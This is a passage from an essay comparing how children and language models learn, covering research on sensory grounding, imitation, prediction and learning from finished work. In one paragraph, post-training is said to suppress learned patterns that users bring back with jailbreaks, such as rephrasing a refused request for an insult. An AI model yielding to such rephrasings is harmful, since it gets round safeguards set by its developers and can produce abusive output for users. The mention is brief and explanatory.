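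After about thirty hours of this, the walkers behaved like normal kittens. They put out their paws when lowered towards a table, blinked at approaching objects and avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over an apparent drop. The kittens from the gondola didn't put out their paws or blink, and they chose a side of the cliff more or less at random.

The researchers then let the passive kittens run about in a lit room, and within 48 hours they performed normally. So looking without acting had done them no lasting harm. It may not have helped them much either, since 48 hours is no shorter than the thirty hours the walkers had needed from the start.

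The experiment shows that an animal has to move to learn to steer its movements by sight. Held and Hein didn't test what the passive kittens knew about the objects around them, and there is no obvious reason why learning a language should depend on movement in the same way. *Toddling into language* (Sieratzki and Woll, 2002) suggests that it doesn't. The study looked at toddlers with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles but doesn't affect the mind. The children had never walked, yet their language was at least on schedule. They could still reach, point and be carried to things, however, so their experience was much less passive than the kittens'.

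The evidence on sight is much richer. Landau and Gleitman (1985), in *Language and Experience*, followed a blind girl they called Kelli as she learned to talk. When asked to look up, Kelli kept her head still and raised her hands, whereas sighted three-year-olds wearing a blindfold tilt their heads back. When the researchers told her to touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it, and when they let her look, she ran her hands all over it. She had worked out that looking meant exploring with the sense one uses to find out about things, which for her was touch.

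She also learned that tables and flowers can have a colour but ideas can't, and that she would have to ask a sighted person what colour a thing was. Landau and Gleitman concluded that she couldn't have learned the meanings of words such as "look" and "see" just from what was around her when she heard them. They thought that a child can learn much of a verb's meaning from the sentences it appears in. Language models get a great deal of this sort of information.

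Research with blind adults shows both the strengths and limits of such learning. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and height and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially on everything except colour.

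The mistakes blind participants made suggested that they worked out what animals look like by reasoning, rather than by remembering what sighted people say, for instance that elephants are grey. They seemed to infer an animal's looks from what kind of animal it was and where it lived, so that bats would have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. If they had relied on remembered descriptions, they should have done best on whatever sighted people find easiest to put into words. That was colour, on which the blind and sighted groups agreed least.

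A follow-up by Kim and colleagues (2021), *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found a similar split. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that a banana is yellow. But they knew equally well that two bananas will probably be the same colour while two cars may not, and they gave similar reasons.

A person can form a mostly normal picture of the visible world through language and reasoning, without ever seeing it. This gives some support to the idea that a text-trained model could do so too, but blind people can still touch, hear and move. A blind person who learns that a fish is slippery has probably held a bar of wet soap. The evidence therefore doesn't show that people could do without all their senses at once.

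### What models gain from pictures and bodies

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) had several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated on many scales. Some scales had little to do with the body, such as how pleasant a thing is. Others measured how much people experience a thing through sight, smell or touch, or by acting on it with the hand, mouth or foot.

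The models resembled people most on scales that had little to do with the body, less on sensory scales, and least on scales about movement. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on visual scales. These results fit the idea that text conveys what people say about things better than what it is like to handle them. The results are weaker evidence that images helped, because GPT-4 and Gemini differ from their text-only predecessors in much more than training on images. The ratings are also judgements about words, so a model that gives "spoon" a poor score for hand movement might still describe quite well how to hold one.

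A cleaner test of what vision adds would train a model only on what one child saw and heard. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong et al., 2024) comes close to this. It used recordings from a camera that a boy wore on his head now and then between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video, about 1% of his waking hours over that period, yielded 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The model learned to give similar representations to a frame and the words spoken at the time, and dissimilar ones to frames and unrelated words.

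The team then showed the model four pictures and a word such as "ball". It picked the right picture 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and did almost as well as a much larger model trained on images and captions from the web. When the team shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, performance fell to about chance. The model also applied some words to clean photographs of objects it had never seen, though it was right only 35% of the time.

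This is the strongest sign that what a child ordinarily sees and hears is enough to start linking words to things, without inborn knowledge of language. However, the test covered only 22 words, nearly all for things one can point to, and the model received typed words, while the boy had to pick them out of a stream of sound. The boy also aimed the camera himself, so the model learned from what a child had chosen to look at and had no control over what it saw, a little like the kitten in the gondola.

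Pictures have done much less for models' language skills. In BabyLM's 2025 image track, half of the 100 million words came with pictures. Charpentier and colleagues report that the organisers' two image-text models scored 54.7 and 55.8 on the language tests. GPT-2, trained on text alone, scored 55.4, and the best version of GPT-BERT scored 63.0. No entry to the track beat the organisers' models, and Choshen and colleagues give this as one reason for ending the separate track in 2026. One team in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* reported beating earlier baselines, but its image-trained models still did worse than text-only ones on tests of language alone.

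The contest's design may partly explain this result, as the organisers acknowledge. Entrants had to use images that someone else's network had already processed, and captions replaced much of the conversation and stories. Even so, if sight were the main reason children need so few words, one would expect some sign of it here.

Models with far more pictures still see poorly in some ways. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, a set of 388 tasks such as following a line through a tangle or counting blocks in a stack. Adults scored 94.1%, while the best model, an early version of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. In a comparison with 80 children, most models did worse than the average three-year-old. These were the leading models of late 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but the result is evidence against the idea that adding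 images gives a model what a child gets from looking.

A newer benchmark, EgoBabyVLM, uses footage closer to a child's own view. According to DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, researchers at Meta, Stanford and elsewhere built it this year, and it contains about a thousand hours of video from cameras on the heads of infants and toddlers. Current models that handle tidy images well had disappointing results on it. Babies see things half-hidden and at odd angles, and their parents talk about objects that are no longer in the room.

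Training on text has so far helped models control robots more than training on robot data has helped them with other tasks. *RT-2* (Brohan et al., 2023) took a model already trained on web text and images and trained it further on recorded robot demonstrations, with the robot's movements written out as tokens. With objects and settings that the demonstrations hadn't covered, the resulting model succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, which had learned mostly from robot data. Branwen notes the same pattern more generally and says that training on robot data has shown no transfer to other tasks yet, citing DeepMind's 2022 model Gato. Robot data are scarce compared with text, so it is too early to say what a model would learn from having a body for as long as a child does, but the existing evidence gives little support to the view that a body has to come first.

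### Putting the three questions

Children and language models differ in how much language they receive at every stage of the model's training, and the gap has grown since Frank measured it. A model trained only on text also lacks a child's senses, but this difference is shrinking because many current assistants have also trained on images. Nearly all of them still lack touch, taste and the experience of moving themselves.

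Lacking a sense impairs human learning surprisingly little. People blind from birth learn to talk and reason, and they know most of what sighted people know about how things look, though not always what colour things are. Children who hear a tenth as much talk as others still learn their language. Missing experience does impair the skills that depend on it, such as an animal's ability to guide a paw by sight. Nobody has grown up without any senses, so this evidence can't rule out that people need at least one good source of information about the world besides language.

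Images help a model match words to things and probably judge concepts more as people do, but they haven't made it learn grammar from less text. More words help, and the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples seems to require billions of them. A model trained on only as many words as a child hears therefore lacks something that a child has, and the results with blind children and with image-trained models both suggest that this is mostly something other than sight. Frank's other two candidates, what evolution built into the brain and the people who talk with the child, remain possible explanations.

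In the argument from human culture, this evidence barely weakens the transmission claim or the first-stage claim. Blind people learn a great deal through language that they could never check for themselves, and robots do better when their training starts from text and images. The evidence weakens the sufficiency claim more, because none of it suggests that text alone could teach anybody to eat with a spoon.

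## From seeing an act to doing it

A girl who has watched her father use a spoon still has to work out how to make her own hand do the same, and she has to want to. A language model in pretraining skips both steps. Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI built on the brain's learning methods might behave, considers this a profound difference between people and language models. Most of the evidence on whether he is right comes from psychologists who weren't thinking about language models.

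### Byrnes's claim

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes writes that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". When a model generates text, a program usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The single training step in the four-token example, on text where a writer put "spoon" after "She picked up the", would therefore make the model write "spoon" there 37% of the time instead of 15%.

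Byrnes argues that when a person watches somebody else, their brain learns to predict the next sight or sound. To act, the brain sends commands to the muscles of the person's own arms and mouth, and those commands are different from its predictions.

So watching someone act teaches the observer facts. Byrnes imagines a person without inborn social drives who sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. After a few minutes Ahmed gets an ice cream, and nobody minds. The observer now knows that one can join the queue, what happens to people who do, and something about what Ahmed wants. But this won't make him join unless he already likes ice cream. Byrnes compares it to watching water run over a cliff, which doesn't make anyone want to jump.

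Most people do have social drives, so seeing Ahmed also affects what they want. They may feel sorry for him, or decide that the ice cream window is for losers. Similarly, you are more likely to start skateboarding if someone you admire does, and less likely if someone you despise does. Byrnes concludes that people imitate because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire always ultimately comes from the brain's reward signals. A model that has only been pretrained continues human text without any such desire.

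Byrnes thinks "hallucination" is a reasonable name for a model's habit of making up things like book titles, because a model fresh from pretraining outputs roughly what it expects to read. Many people have complained that "confabulation" would be more accurate than "hallucination", the usual term.

His larger purpose is to warn about future AI. He attributes about 99% of the skill in current models' output to imitation, partly based on figures he calls somewhat made up, and he thinks their mostly decent manners came along with the skill. He doesn't expect such manners from a system that learns only from rewards. The narrower claim about seeing and doing can be tested separately from that prediction.

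A language model learns how probable a continuation is in its context. If a story says that a girl despises the boy on the skateboard, a good model will probably give a lower probability to her buying a skateboard. It can therefore reproduce selective copying as something that people in stories do, although its own training involved no such selection.

### The correspondence problem

Psychologists and roboticists call the girl's first task the correspondence problem. The learner has to find the movement of her own body that matches one she has seen in another body. This is much harder for some movements than for others.

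- Hands. The girl can see her own hand and compare it with her father's, although his is larger and, from across the table, appears the other way round.
- Voices. She can hear whether her "spoon" sounds like his, but she can't see what his tongue does to produce it.
- Faces. She sees his face and only feels her own. Nothing about the sight of a tongue coming out obviously resembles the feeling of sticking one out.

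Byrnes mentions a demonstration by Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, who show a frame from a film and ask what actions the people in it are performing. The frame doesn't include the commands sent to anybody's muscles, whereas a written text includes the equivalent, the tokens the writer chose.

This advantage comes from text, and machines don't automatically have it when they learn physical actions. The demonstrations used to train RT-2, a model that controls robots, worked as examples because they recorded the robot's own movements. A film of a person clearing a table would have left the robot with a problem like the girl's.

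### What Bandura's children learned and what they did

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied the second task, wanting to do the act, in an experiment published in 1965. He showed 66 nursery-school children a film in which an adult attacked a Bobo doll, a large inflatable figure, in several unusual ways. The film had three endings. In one, a second adult praised the attacker and gave him sweets and a drink. In another, the second adult scolded and hit him. In the third, nothing happened to him.

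Each child then had time alone in a room with a Bobo doll and other toys. The University of Texas at El Paso's teaching page *Albert Bandura* reports that the children who had seen the attacker punished copied him less than the other two groups did. Afterwards the experimenter offered every child juice and stickers for each of the adult's acts the child could show, and the difference between the groups disappeared. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, virtually all the children could now reproduce what they had seen.

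The children in the punished group had therefore learned as much as the others but had not shown it. This was hard to reconcile with the leading theory of the time, by Neal Miller and John Dollard, which held that a child learns to imitate by copying an act and receiving a reward for it. The children in Bandura's study learned the acts before anyone had rewarded them. The textbook compares the result to Edward Tolman's work on latent learning, in which rats explored a maze without food and showed that they knew the way only once there was food at the end.

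Bandura's conclusion that learning doesn't need reward fits Byrnes's account well, because Byrnes says only that reward governs whether people act on what they have seen, not that it governs whether they take it in. The experiment doesn't address the correspondence problem, because three- to five-year-olds already know how to hit and kick.

A language model in pretraining would learn differently from the film. Suppose somebody wrote it up as two stories, identical except for the ending. Training on either story would raise the probability of the attack by the same amount, since the loss on the words describing the attack doesn't depend on what comes after them. The model would also learn that a scolding often follows an attack, but this wouldn't make the attack any less likely in that context.

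The contrast is weaker after post-training. Byrnes describes post-training as favouring some of the patterns learned in pretraining over others, more than building new ones. The disfavoured patterns often survive, and users regularly find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that bring them out. A model that refuses to write an insult, then writes one when somebody rephrases the request, is a little like a child from the punished group who copies the act once offered juice. So models, like people, can have a gap between what they know and what they do, though in people it is there from the start.

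### Copying that nobody chose

The best evidence against Byrnes comes from experiments on automatic imitation. *Compatibility between observed and executed finger movements* (Brass and colleagues, 2000) asked people to lift one finger or another depending on which number appeared, while a hand on the screen also lifted a finger. Although the hand was irrelevant to the task, people responded faster when it lifted the same finger they had to lift, and slower when it lifted the other one. The effect is one of the more reliable ones in psychology. *Automatic Imitation* (Cracco and colleagues, 2018) pooled 161 studies and found a large average effect.

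Something similar happens outside such tasks. In *The Chameleon Effect* (1999), Chartrand and Bargh had people work alongside a stranger who kept rubbing her face or shaking her foot. The participants did more of whatever the stranger was doing, and hardly any noticed. Lhermitte, Pillon and Serdaru (1986) described a stronger form in patients with damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain most involved in holding back and planning actions. These patients copied the examiner's gestures although nobody had asked them to.

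The finger movements are hard to describe as something people wanted to copy, since copying the wrong finger made them worse at the task. Byrnes could answer that the motive was unconscious, but if any copying can be put down to an unconscious motive, no observation could count against the claim. A better reading is that seeing an act gives people a slight push towards doing it, which they usually suppress when it doesn't suit them. The patients' behaviour fits this reading, because they seem to have lost some of the ability to suppress the push.

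In healthy adults, though, the push causes only a fraction of a second's delay or a few extra touches of the face. It doesn't make them join a queue for ice cream. Byrnes's claim holds for acts of any consequence, but is somewhat too strong as a claim about all imitation.

Another objection is that people absorb much of their culture without any identifiable reward. Byrnes agrees that people learn to predict without rewards, so a counterexample has to involve something people do. Accents are therefore a better candidate than infants' learning to expect a hidden toy to still be there. Sancier and Fowler (1997) recorded a Brazilian woman who divided her time between Brazil and the United States. After some months in either country, her consonants had shifted slightly towards the local ones, even when she was speaking the other country's language. She probably didn't want her Portuguese to sound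 more American. She was only one speaker, and she may have had unconscious reasons for fitting in, but accents suggest that people do a good deal of copying in ordinary life without an obvious motive.

### Whether newborns imitate

If babies could imitate from birth, they would have to inherit a solution to the correspondence problem. In *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates*, Meltzoff and Moore (1977) reported imitation in infants two to three weeks old. The infants watched an adult stick out his tongue, open his mouth, push out his lips or move his fingers in sequence. Observers who didn't know which gesture an infant had seen watched recordings and judged which one the infant was making. By these judgments, infants made the gesture they had seen more often than the other gestures. In a second experiment, the infants had a dummy in their mouths while they watched, so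 they couldn't copy the gesture until it was taken out, and they still copied it. Meltzoff and Moore later reported imitation in infants less than an hour old.

The first experiment had only six infants and the second only twelve. Part of the result also had a simpler explanation. Young infants tend to stick out their tongues when something interests them, and Susan Jones found that flashing lights and music could have the same effect as an adult's face.

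Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They showed 106 infants eleven things at one, three, six and nine weeks. Nine were human gestures, expressions or sounds, and two involved only objects, such as a spoon coming out of a tube. An infant who imitates should stick out its tongue more after seeing someone do the same than after seeing anything else. The infants didn't, and they didn't match any of the other gestures in this way either. When the researchers compared only a few of the conditions, as many earlier studies had, the infants sometimes seemed to imitate.

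Meltzoff and several colleagues replied in 2018 with a list of eleven flaws in the design. They also reanalysed the data and found that the infants had imitated tongue protrusion at all four ages. This would support imitation of only that gesture, which infants also make when something interests them.

A later meta-analysis, *Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* (Davis and colleagues, 2021), mostly by the same team as the 2016 study, pooled 336 results from 33 samples and found a clear positive effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. But the results varied enormously between studies. Differences between research groups explained the variation, but none of thirteen features of the methods did. Davis and colleagues suggest that some groups may be better at eliciting a real ability, perhaps through details of procedure that nobody has written down. They also suggest that the ability may not exist,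 and that some groups may have analysed their data in ways that favoured a positive result.

The second explanation looks more likely given the 2016 result, but the question isn't settled. Even if newborns do copy someone sticking out their tongue, such a narrow ability wouldn't help them learn to use a spoon.

### How children might learn to imitate

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that children learn to imitate in much the way that they learn to read. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that imitation depends on a large set of learned links, each joining the sight of a movement to the command that produces it. A link forms when a child repeatedly sees a movement while making it. Several everyday situations provide this experience:

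- The child watches her own hands as they move.
- She makes a face, and an adult makes the same face back.
- She claps, bounces or sings in time with other people.
- She looks in a mirror.

The adult's copying is especially important for facial expressions, because infants can't see their own faces. An infant smiles, sees the adult smile straight afterwards, and links the two. On this account, infants learn to imitate because adults imitate them first.

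Different experience can change the links, as it should if experience builds them. Watching someone move an index finger normally makes the muscle for one's own index finger slightly more excitable. In *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*, Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007) trained adults to move the little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and the index finger whenever they saw a little finger move. After the training, seeing an index finger move had more effect on the muscle of the little finger. A fixed, inborn mapping would be harder to reverse, although evolution could still have provided an initial mapping that training then altered.

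There is less evidence from infants, but it points the same way. De Klerk, Lamy-Yang and Southgate (2018) measured tiny muscle movements in the faces of four-month-olds as they watched other people's expressions. Infants whose mothers copied their faces more in play showed more mimicry. The mothers' copying was not related to the infants' mimicry of hand movements, which makes it less likely that some infants were simply more sociable. However, this is one correlational study, and mothers may copy more when their babies are already responsive.

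Heyes's account changes how we should interpret Sutton's remark that he saw infants wave their hands in their first six months but not imitate. The remark is roughly right as a description. Newborn imitation is doubtful at best, and when Jones (2007) asked parents to demonstrate eight simple behaviours to 162 infants aged 6 to 20 months, the infants began copying different behaviours at different ages, mostly in their second year. Sutton also seems right that a baby has to discover for herself which movements make a sound. Oller and Eilers (1988), in *The Role of Audition in Infant Babbling*, found that hearing infants produce well-formed syllables within their first ten months and deaf infants don't, so babies apparently need to hear the results of their own attempts.

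But if Heyes is right, waving is partly how the baby becomes able to imitate, and the people who smile back at her help her do so. Patel was wrong to say that imitation comes first. Sutton would be wrong to infer that imitation matters little because it starts late, since reading matters even though children can't read at three.

Researchers at OpenAI faced a similar problem when they wanted a program to learn the video game Minecraft from films of people playing it, which show the screen but not the keys the players pressed. *Video PreTraining* (Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes how they first paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while recording both the screen and the keys. They trained one network on these recordings to work out from the film which keys somebody had pressed, and used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video. They could then use ordinary behaviour cloning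 on the labelled video. The paired recordings linked seeing an act to doing it, as Heyes thinks mirrors, clapping games and smiling parents do for infants. The program's task was easier than an infant's, because the films already showed the game from the player's own point of view.

### Predicting and imitating

Byrnes assumes that pretraining makes a model imitate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, denied this in a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He was answering people who thought a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it.

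Yudkowsky's main example is a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. A writer can easily produce the line "8,633, 89, 97" by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them. But a model predicting the text has to factor 8,633 to get 89. After that, 97 is easy because it takes one division. For primes with hundreds of digits, no known method on ordinary computers can find the factors in a reasonable time. A model that can't factor the product has to guess, with a loss of about 2.3 for most digits of the first prime, and any progress in factoring would lower that loss. Yudkowsky says that no model will be able to factor the products of large primes. His point is that training keeps rewarding ability well beyond what the writer needed.

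Other text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper depends on how an experiment turned out. A writer may have spent days on a paragraph that the model has to predict in one pass, token by token. Even spelling mistakes are harder to predict than to make, because the writer doesn't have to know in advance which mistake they will make.

*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the idea with an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a particular bar. Doing so doesn't make her drunk, and if it did, she would start to confuse them and her predictions would get worse. The page acknowledges that people often do predict each other by becoming a little like each other, for example by letting themselves feel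 some of a friend's anger. It attributes this to their having the same basic brain structure, which a language model doesn't share.

Yudkowsky's argument works well against the belief that learning from human text limits models to human ability, but less well for his conclusion that models are predictors and not imitators. Reviewers of the post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that it draws a conclusion about the trained model from a fact about the training task. Training on a hard task doesn't guarantee becoming good at the hard part. Someone whose job is to predict tomorrow's share prices has an almost impossible task, and may learn only that tomorrow's price will probably be close to today's. In the comments, Yudkowsky defended the weaker, true claim that being human isn't enough to solve the task a model trains on.

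A trained model might even predict people by doing what they do. If a text contains a worked solution to a maths problem, the most efficient way to predict the next line may be to carry out the next step. A model that learned this would be both predicting and imitating, and the difficulty of factoring large numbers doesn't rule it out. Researchers would have to look inside trained models to find out how much of their ability works this way.

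The actress passage gives good reasons why predicting drunks shouldn't make the actress drunk, but drunkenness makes prediction harder, and many human traits don't. Knowing how to cook or do sums would help her predict cooks and accountants. A model could well learn such abilities from text while remaining quite unlike a person in other ways.

Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's accounts are mostly compatible. Yudkowsky describes what training rewards, which is prediction, and Byrnes describes the output a program produces by sampling from those predictions, which looks like imitation. A child also learns to predict other people by watching them, but unlike the model's predictions, hers become acts only through her body and her wishes.

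### Whether the shortcut matters

The difference holds for pretraining on text, where a model needs neither a matching body nor a motive. It is smaller in other kinds of training. A machine that learns from film also has the correspondence problem of matching the movements it sees to its own body, and post-training gives a model something like the gap Bandura found in children between knowing how to do something and doing it.

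Whether people would learn worse without these steps depends on the step. A girl who could copy her father's movements on sight, without having to find the right muscles, would probably learn faster, although she would also copy a grip that suits a much larger hand. Selective copying seems to help, because it lets children learn from an adult's bad example without following it. Henrich's explanation of how the cassava procedure spread also relies on it, since a good recipe would have no advantage over a bad one if everyone copied everyone equally. Pretraining comes close to copying everyone equally, because a token counts the same whoever wrote it, and a mistake that appears often enough becomes a probable continuation.

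Models do benefit from a form of selective copying. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) compared several ways of stopping models from reproducing offensive text, private information and badly formatted code. The best method scored each piece of training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned from all the text and was then prompted with the "good" marker. It produced as little as a tenth of the unwanted material that an ordinarily trained model did, and performed about as well on other tasks. Like the children in the punished group, it learned from examples it didn't then imitate.

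So the missing selection does little to weaken the first-stage claim, because developers can supply it before, during or after pretraining. It counts slightly against the sufficiency claim, because in that experiment a separate scoring program judged which text to copy, and ordinary next-token training would have treated good and bad text alike.

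## Finished work and the steps that produced it

The girl at dinner sees her father load the spoon, level it and slow down as it nears his mouth. If she arrived after the meal, she would find an empty bowl and a dirty spoon, and she would struggle to work out what he had done with them. Much of the text that language models train on is like the empty bowl, because people usually write down their conclusions but not how they reached them. Such text lacks the process information that the girl gets by watching.

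### What "37 × 48 = 1776" leaves out

Suppose somebody writes "37 × 48 = 1776" on a web page. They probably multiplied 37 by 40 to get 1480, multiplied 37 by 8 to get 296, and added the two. These steps aren't on the page, so a model in pretraining has to predict "1776" straight after the equals sign.

Call the question *x*, the answer *y* and the unwritten steps *z*. The writer could have gone about it in several ways, so the probability of the answer is a sum over all of them:

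p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), summed over every possible z

Each term in the sum is the probability that the writer took a particular series of steps, times the probability that those steps lead to this answer. The table shows an example of the sum with invented figures, where the whole answer is a single token.

| Unwritten steps | Probability of the steps | Probability of "1776" after them | Product | Probability of the steps, given "1776" |
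|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1480 + 296 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.82 |
| 1850 − 74 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.16 |
| 1480 + 286 (a slip) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | under 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The loss on the answer is −log 0.55, or about 0.6, and it depends only on the total. Two models that both give "1776" a probability of 0.55 have the same loss, even if one works through something like the steps and the other has simply met the line before. (1776 is also a famous year, so a model could favour it for reasons that have nothing to do with multiplication.)

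Training can therefore lower the loss by teaching the model either to do the equivalent of the steps internally, before it produces the token, or to go straight from the question to the answer. Going straight to the answer works for small numbers, since there are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers and many of their products appear on the web. It can't work for ten-digit numbers, which form about 8 × 10^19 pairs. If writers always showed their working, the model would need only single-digit products, place value and addition, and it could predict each line of working from the one before.

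The last column of the table shows each product divided by the total. Once the answer is known, the slip becomes very unlikely, so steps are easier to infer from a result than to find without one. But a reader can't tell from the answer which of the two correct methods the writer used.

### Failed drafts and hidden reasons

Finished work also usually leaves out the failed attempts. Someone who first got 1766, noticed the mistake and fixed it leaves only 1776 on the page, so a reader doesn't learn that the mistake is easy to make or how to catch it. If the films of Kota had kept only his successes with a spoon, nearly all of his attempts would be missing. Some writers do publish their failures, for example in forum threads and the revision histories of computer programs, but most don't. The missing failures probably contribute to the build-up of small errors in behaviour cloning, because a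 system that has made a mistake faces a situation that few demonstrators recorded.

A text also leaves out things the writer knew. A doctor who notes "start antibiotics" has seen the patient, but the model has only the note. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a closely related problem. In its example, a system learns to drive from recordings of a human driver that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The driver brakes because of a pedestrian, but the light predicts braking so well in the recordings that the system may learn to brake when the light is on. It then predicts the recordings very well but fails to brake for the pedestrian. A system that can't see the dashboard predicts the recordings less well but drives better.

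In this example the learner picks the wrong cue even though the real cause is on film. With text, the real cause is often missing. People who mention a book have usually read it or looked it up, but the text contains only the title. A model that learns to produce titles that sound right without looking them up will sometimes invent one. This may partly explain the made-up book titles that Byrnes mentions.

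### Fishing nets, paper planes and baskets

People also have to learn from finished things, and psychologists have measured how much worse they do as a result. The clearest result comes from *Social Learners Require Process Information to Outperform Individual Learners* (Derex, Godelle and Raymond, 2013), in which 120 people, in groups of five, built virtual fishing nets over 15 rounds. Each player chose a grid, placed ropes of three thicknesses and tied knots, and a program calculated how many fish the net would catch.

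Players had to knot two crossed ropes together before adding another, and had to add thick ropes before thin ones. Breaking either rule lowered the score, so two nets that looked the same could get different scores.

Some groups saw only each other's scores, a second set could also look at pictures of each other's nets, and a third could watch each net being built step by step. Groups that saw the steps did clearly better than the others. Those that saw the finished nets scored somewhat higher than those that saw only scores, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. With eight groups in each condition, the experiment might have missed a modest benefit from seeing finished nets.

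The experimenters wrote the hidden rules themselves, so the result shows what happens when order matters and can't be seen, but not how often real crafts are like this. The best player in each group did about equally well in all three conditions, so seeing the steps mostly helped the others.

*Paper planes gave the opposite result.* Caldwell and Millen (2009), in *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, divided 700 people into 70 small groups and had the members of each group build planes one after another. Depending on the group, newcomers could watch earlier members at work, be taught by them, or see only finished planes and how far they had flown. Any one of these was enough for the planes to improve from one generation of builders to the next. Derex and colleagues reply that a paper plane isn't a hard case, because the folds are all visible and most Western adults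 folded planes as children.

In an experiment published in 2014, Helen Wasielewski, then a doctoral student at Rutgers University, had participants build devices out of reed and clay to hold up as much weight as possible. According to her project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, groups whose members could watch each other building improved over time, while groups that saw only the completed devices didn't.

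Wasielewski's result seems to contradict the paper plane result. The harder task could explain this, but the experiments also differed in what people were told. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (Zwirner and Thornton, 2015) points out that people who saw only finished devices weren't told how much weight each had held, whereas people who saw only finished planes knew how far each had flown. Wasielewski's result may therefore show that people need to see how something is made, or only that they need to know which products are worth copying.

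Zwirner and Thornton had 190 people make baskets out of everyday materials to carry as much rice as possible. The baskets improved about equally in every condition, including the one where people could inspect earlier baskets and learn how much rice they had held. Baskets also improved when one person made six in a row alone. However, baskets broke less often with spoken teaching. After the first basket in each chain of learners, only 1 of the 50 baskets from the teaching chains broke, compared with 14 of 50 where people saw finished baskets and 10 of 50 where they watched others build.

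Lucas, Kings and colleagues (2020), in *The value of teaching increases with tool complexity in cumulative cultural evolution*, varied the difficulty of the task in an experiment with 624 people. Some made a paper boat to hold marbles, whose design is easy to see. Others made a carrier out of pipe-cleaners, whose fuzz hides where one joins the next. For the boats, how people learned made no clear difference. For the carriers, chains of learners with teaching improved faster than chains whose members only watched. But the chains with teaching didn't improve clearly faster than chains that saw only the finished carriers, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that watching is better than inspecting the product.

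People who worked alone, making ten carriers in a row, improved faster than the chains that watched others work or inspected finished carriers. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a later comparison of methods in this field, reports that people who carried on with their own work also greatly outperformed chains of newcomers. This may be because people who made the last version themselves know the whole process, including what they tried and gave up.

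### Flint

Stone tools are a more realistic test, since people made them for millions of years. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, taught 184 students to strike sharp flakes off a lump of flint with a hammerstone. Each learner had five minutes of instruction and practice, then made as many good flakes as possible, and in most conditions then tutored the next person in the chain. In the first of the five conditions, learners saw only finished flakes. In the other four they watched a tutor, and each of these conditions allowed a little more than the one before. The table gives the estimates for the first learner in a chain.

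| What the learner had | Total quality of flakes | Share of flakes that were usable | Chance that a blow gave a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor's finished flakes | 13.0 | 55% | 3% |
| Watching the tutor | 15.7 | 58% | 4% |
| A tutor who could slow down, turn for a better view and adjust the learner's grip | 15.4 | 72% | 6% |
| Gestures as well | 19.8 | 72% | 7% |
| Speech as well | 23.6 | 73% | 10% |

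Learners who watched the flakes being made did very little better than those who saw only the finished flakes, and the ranges of uncertainty for the two groups overlap almost completely. Speech helped most. Learners who could talk with their tutor were about three times as likely to get a usable flake from a blow as those who had only the finished flakes.

Morgan and colleagues think that an observer can see the whole process and still miss what matters, such as the exact point of impact and the angle of the edge, because the blow is too quick. A tutor can slow the blow down, point at the right spot, or say "platform angle", a term for the angle at the edge where the stone should land. Teaching also adds a partner who responds to the learner, so these figures can't be attributed to process information alone.

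The gains faded along the chain, and by the fifth person performance was about the same in every condition. What people said about the angle quickly became inaccurate, while the advice to strike near the edge was passed on for longer.

Participants in the experiment by Morgan and colleagues had only five minutes to learn a craft that takes years, and the researchers admit that the conditions might converge with much more practice. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, gave 28 people stones and a puzzle that needed a cutting tool, but no instruction. Twenty-five of them had no previous knowledge of the techniques, and they worked out the early ones for themselves. People don't strictly need a tutor to make simple flakes, so Morgan and colleagues' experiment is about how quickly they learn.

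Words alone may also be a poor substitute for a demonstration. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, found that people who learned toolmaking from speech alone did worse than people who learned from gestures alone or from both. Someone who reads about toolmaking is in a similar position to the speech-only group, and can't ask questions.

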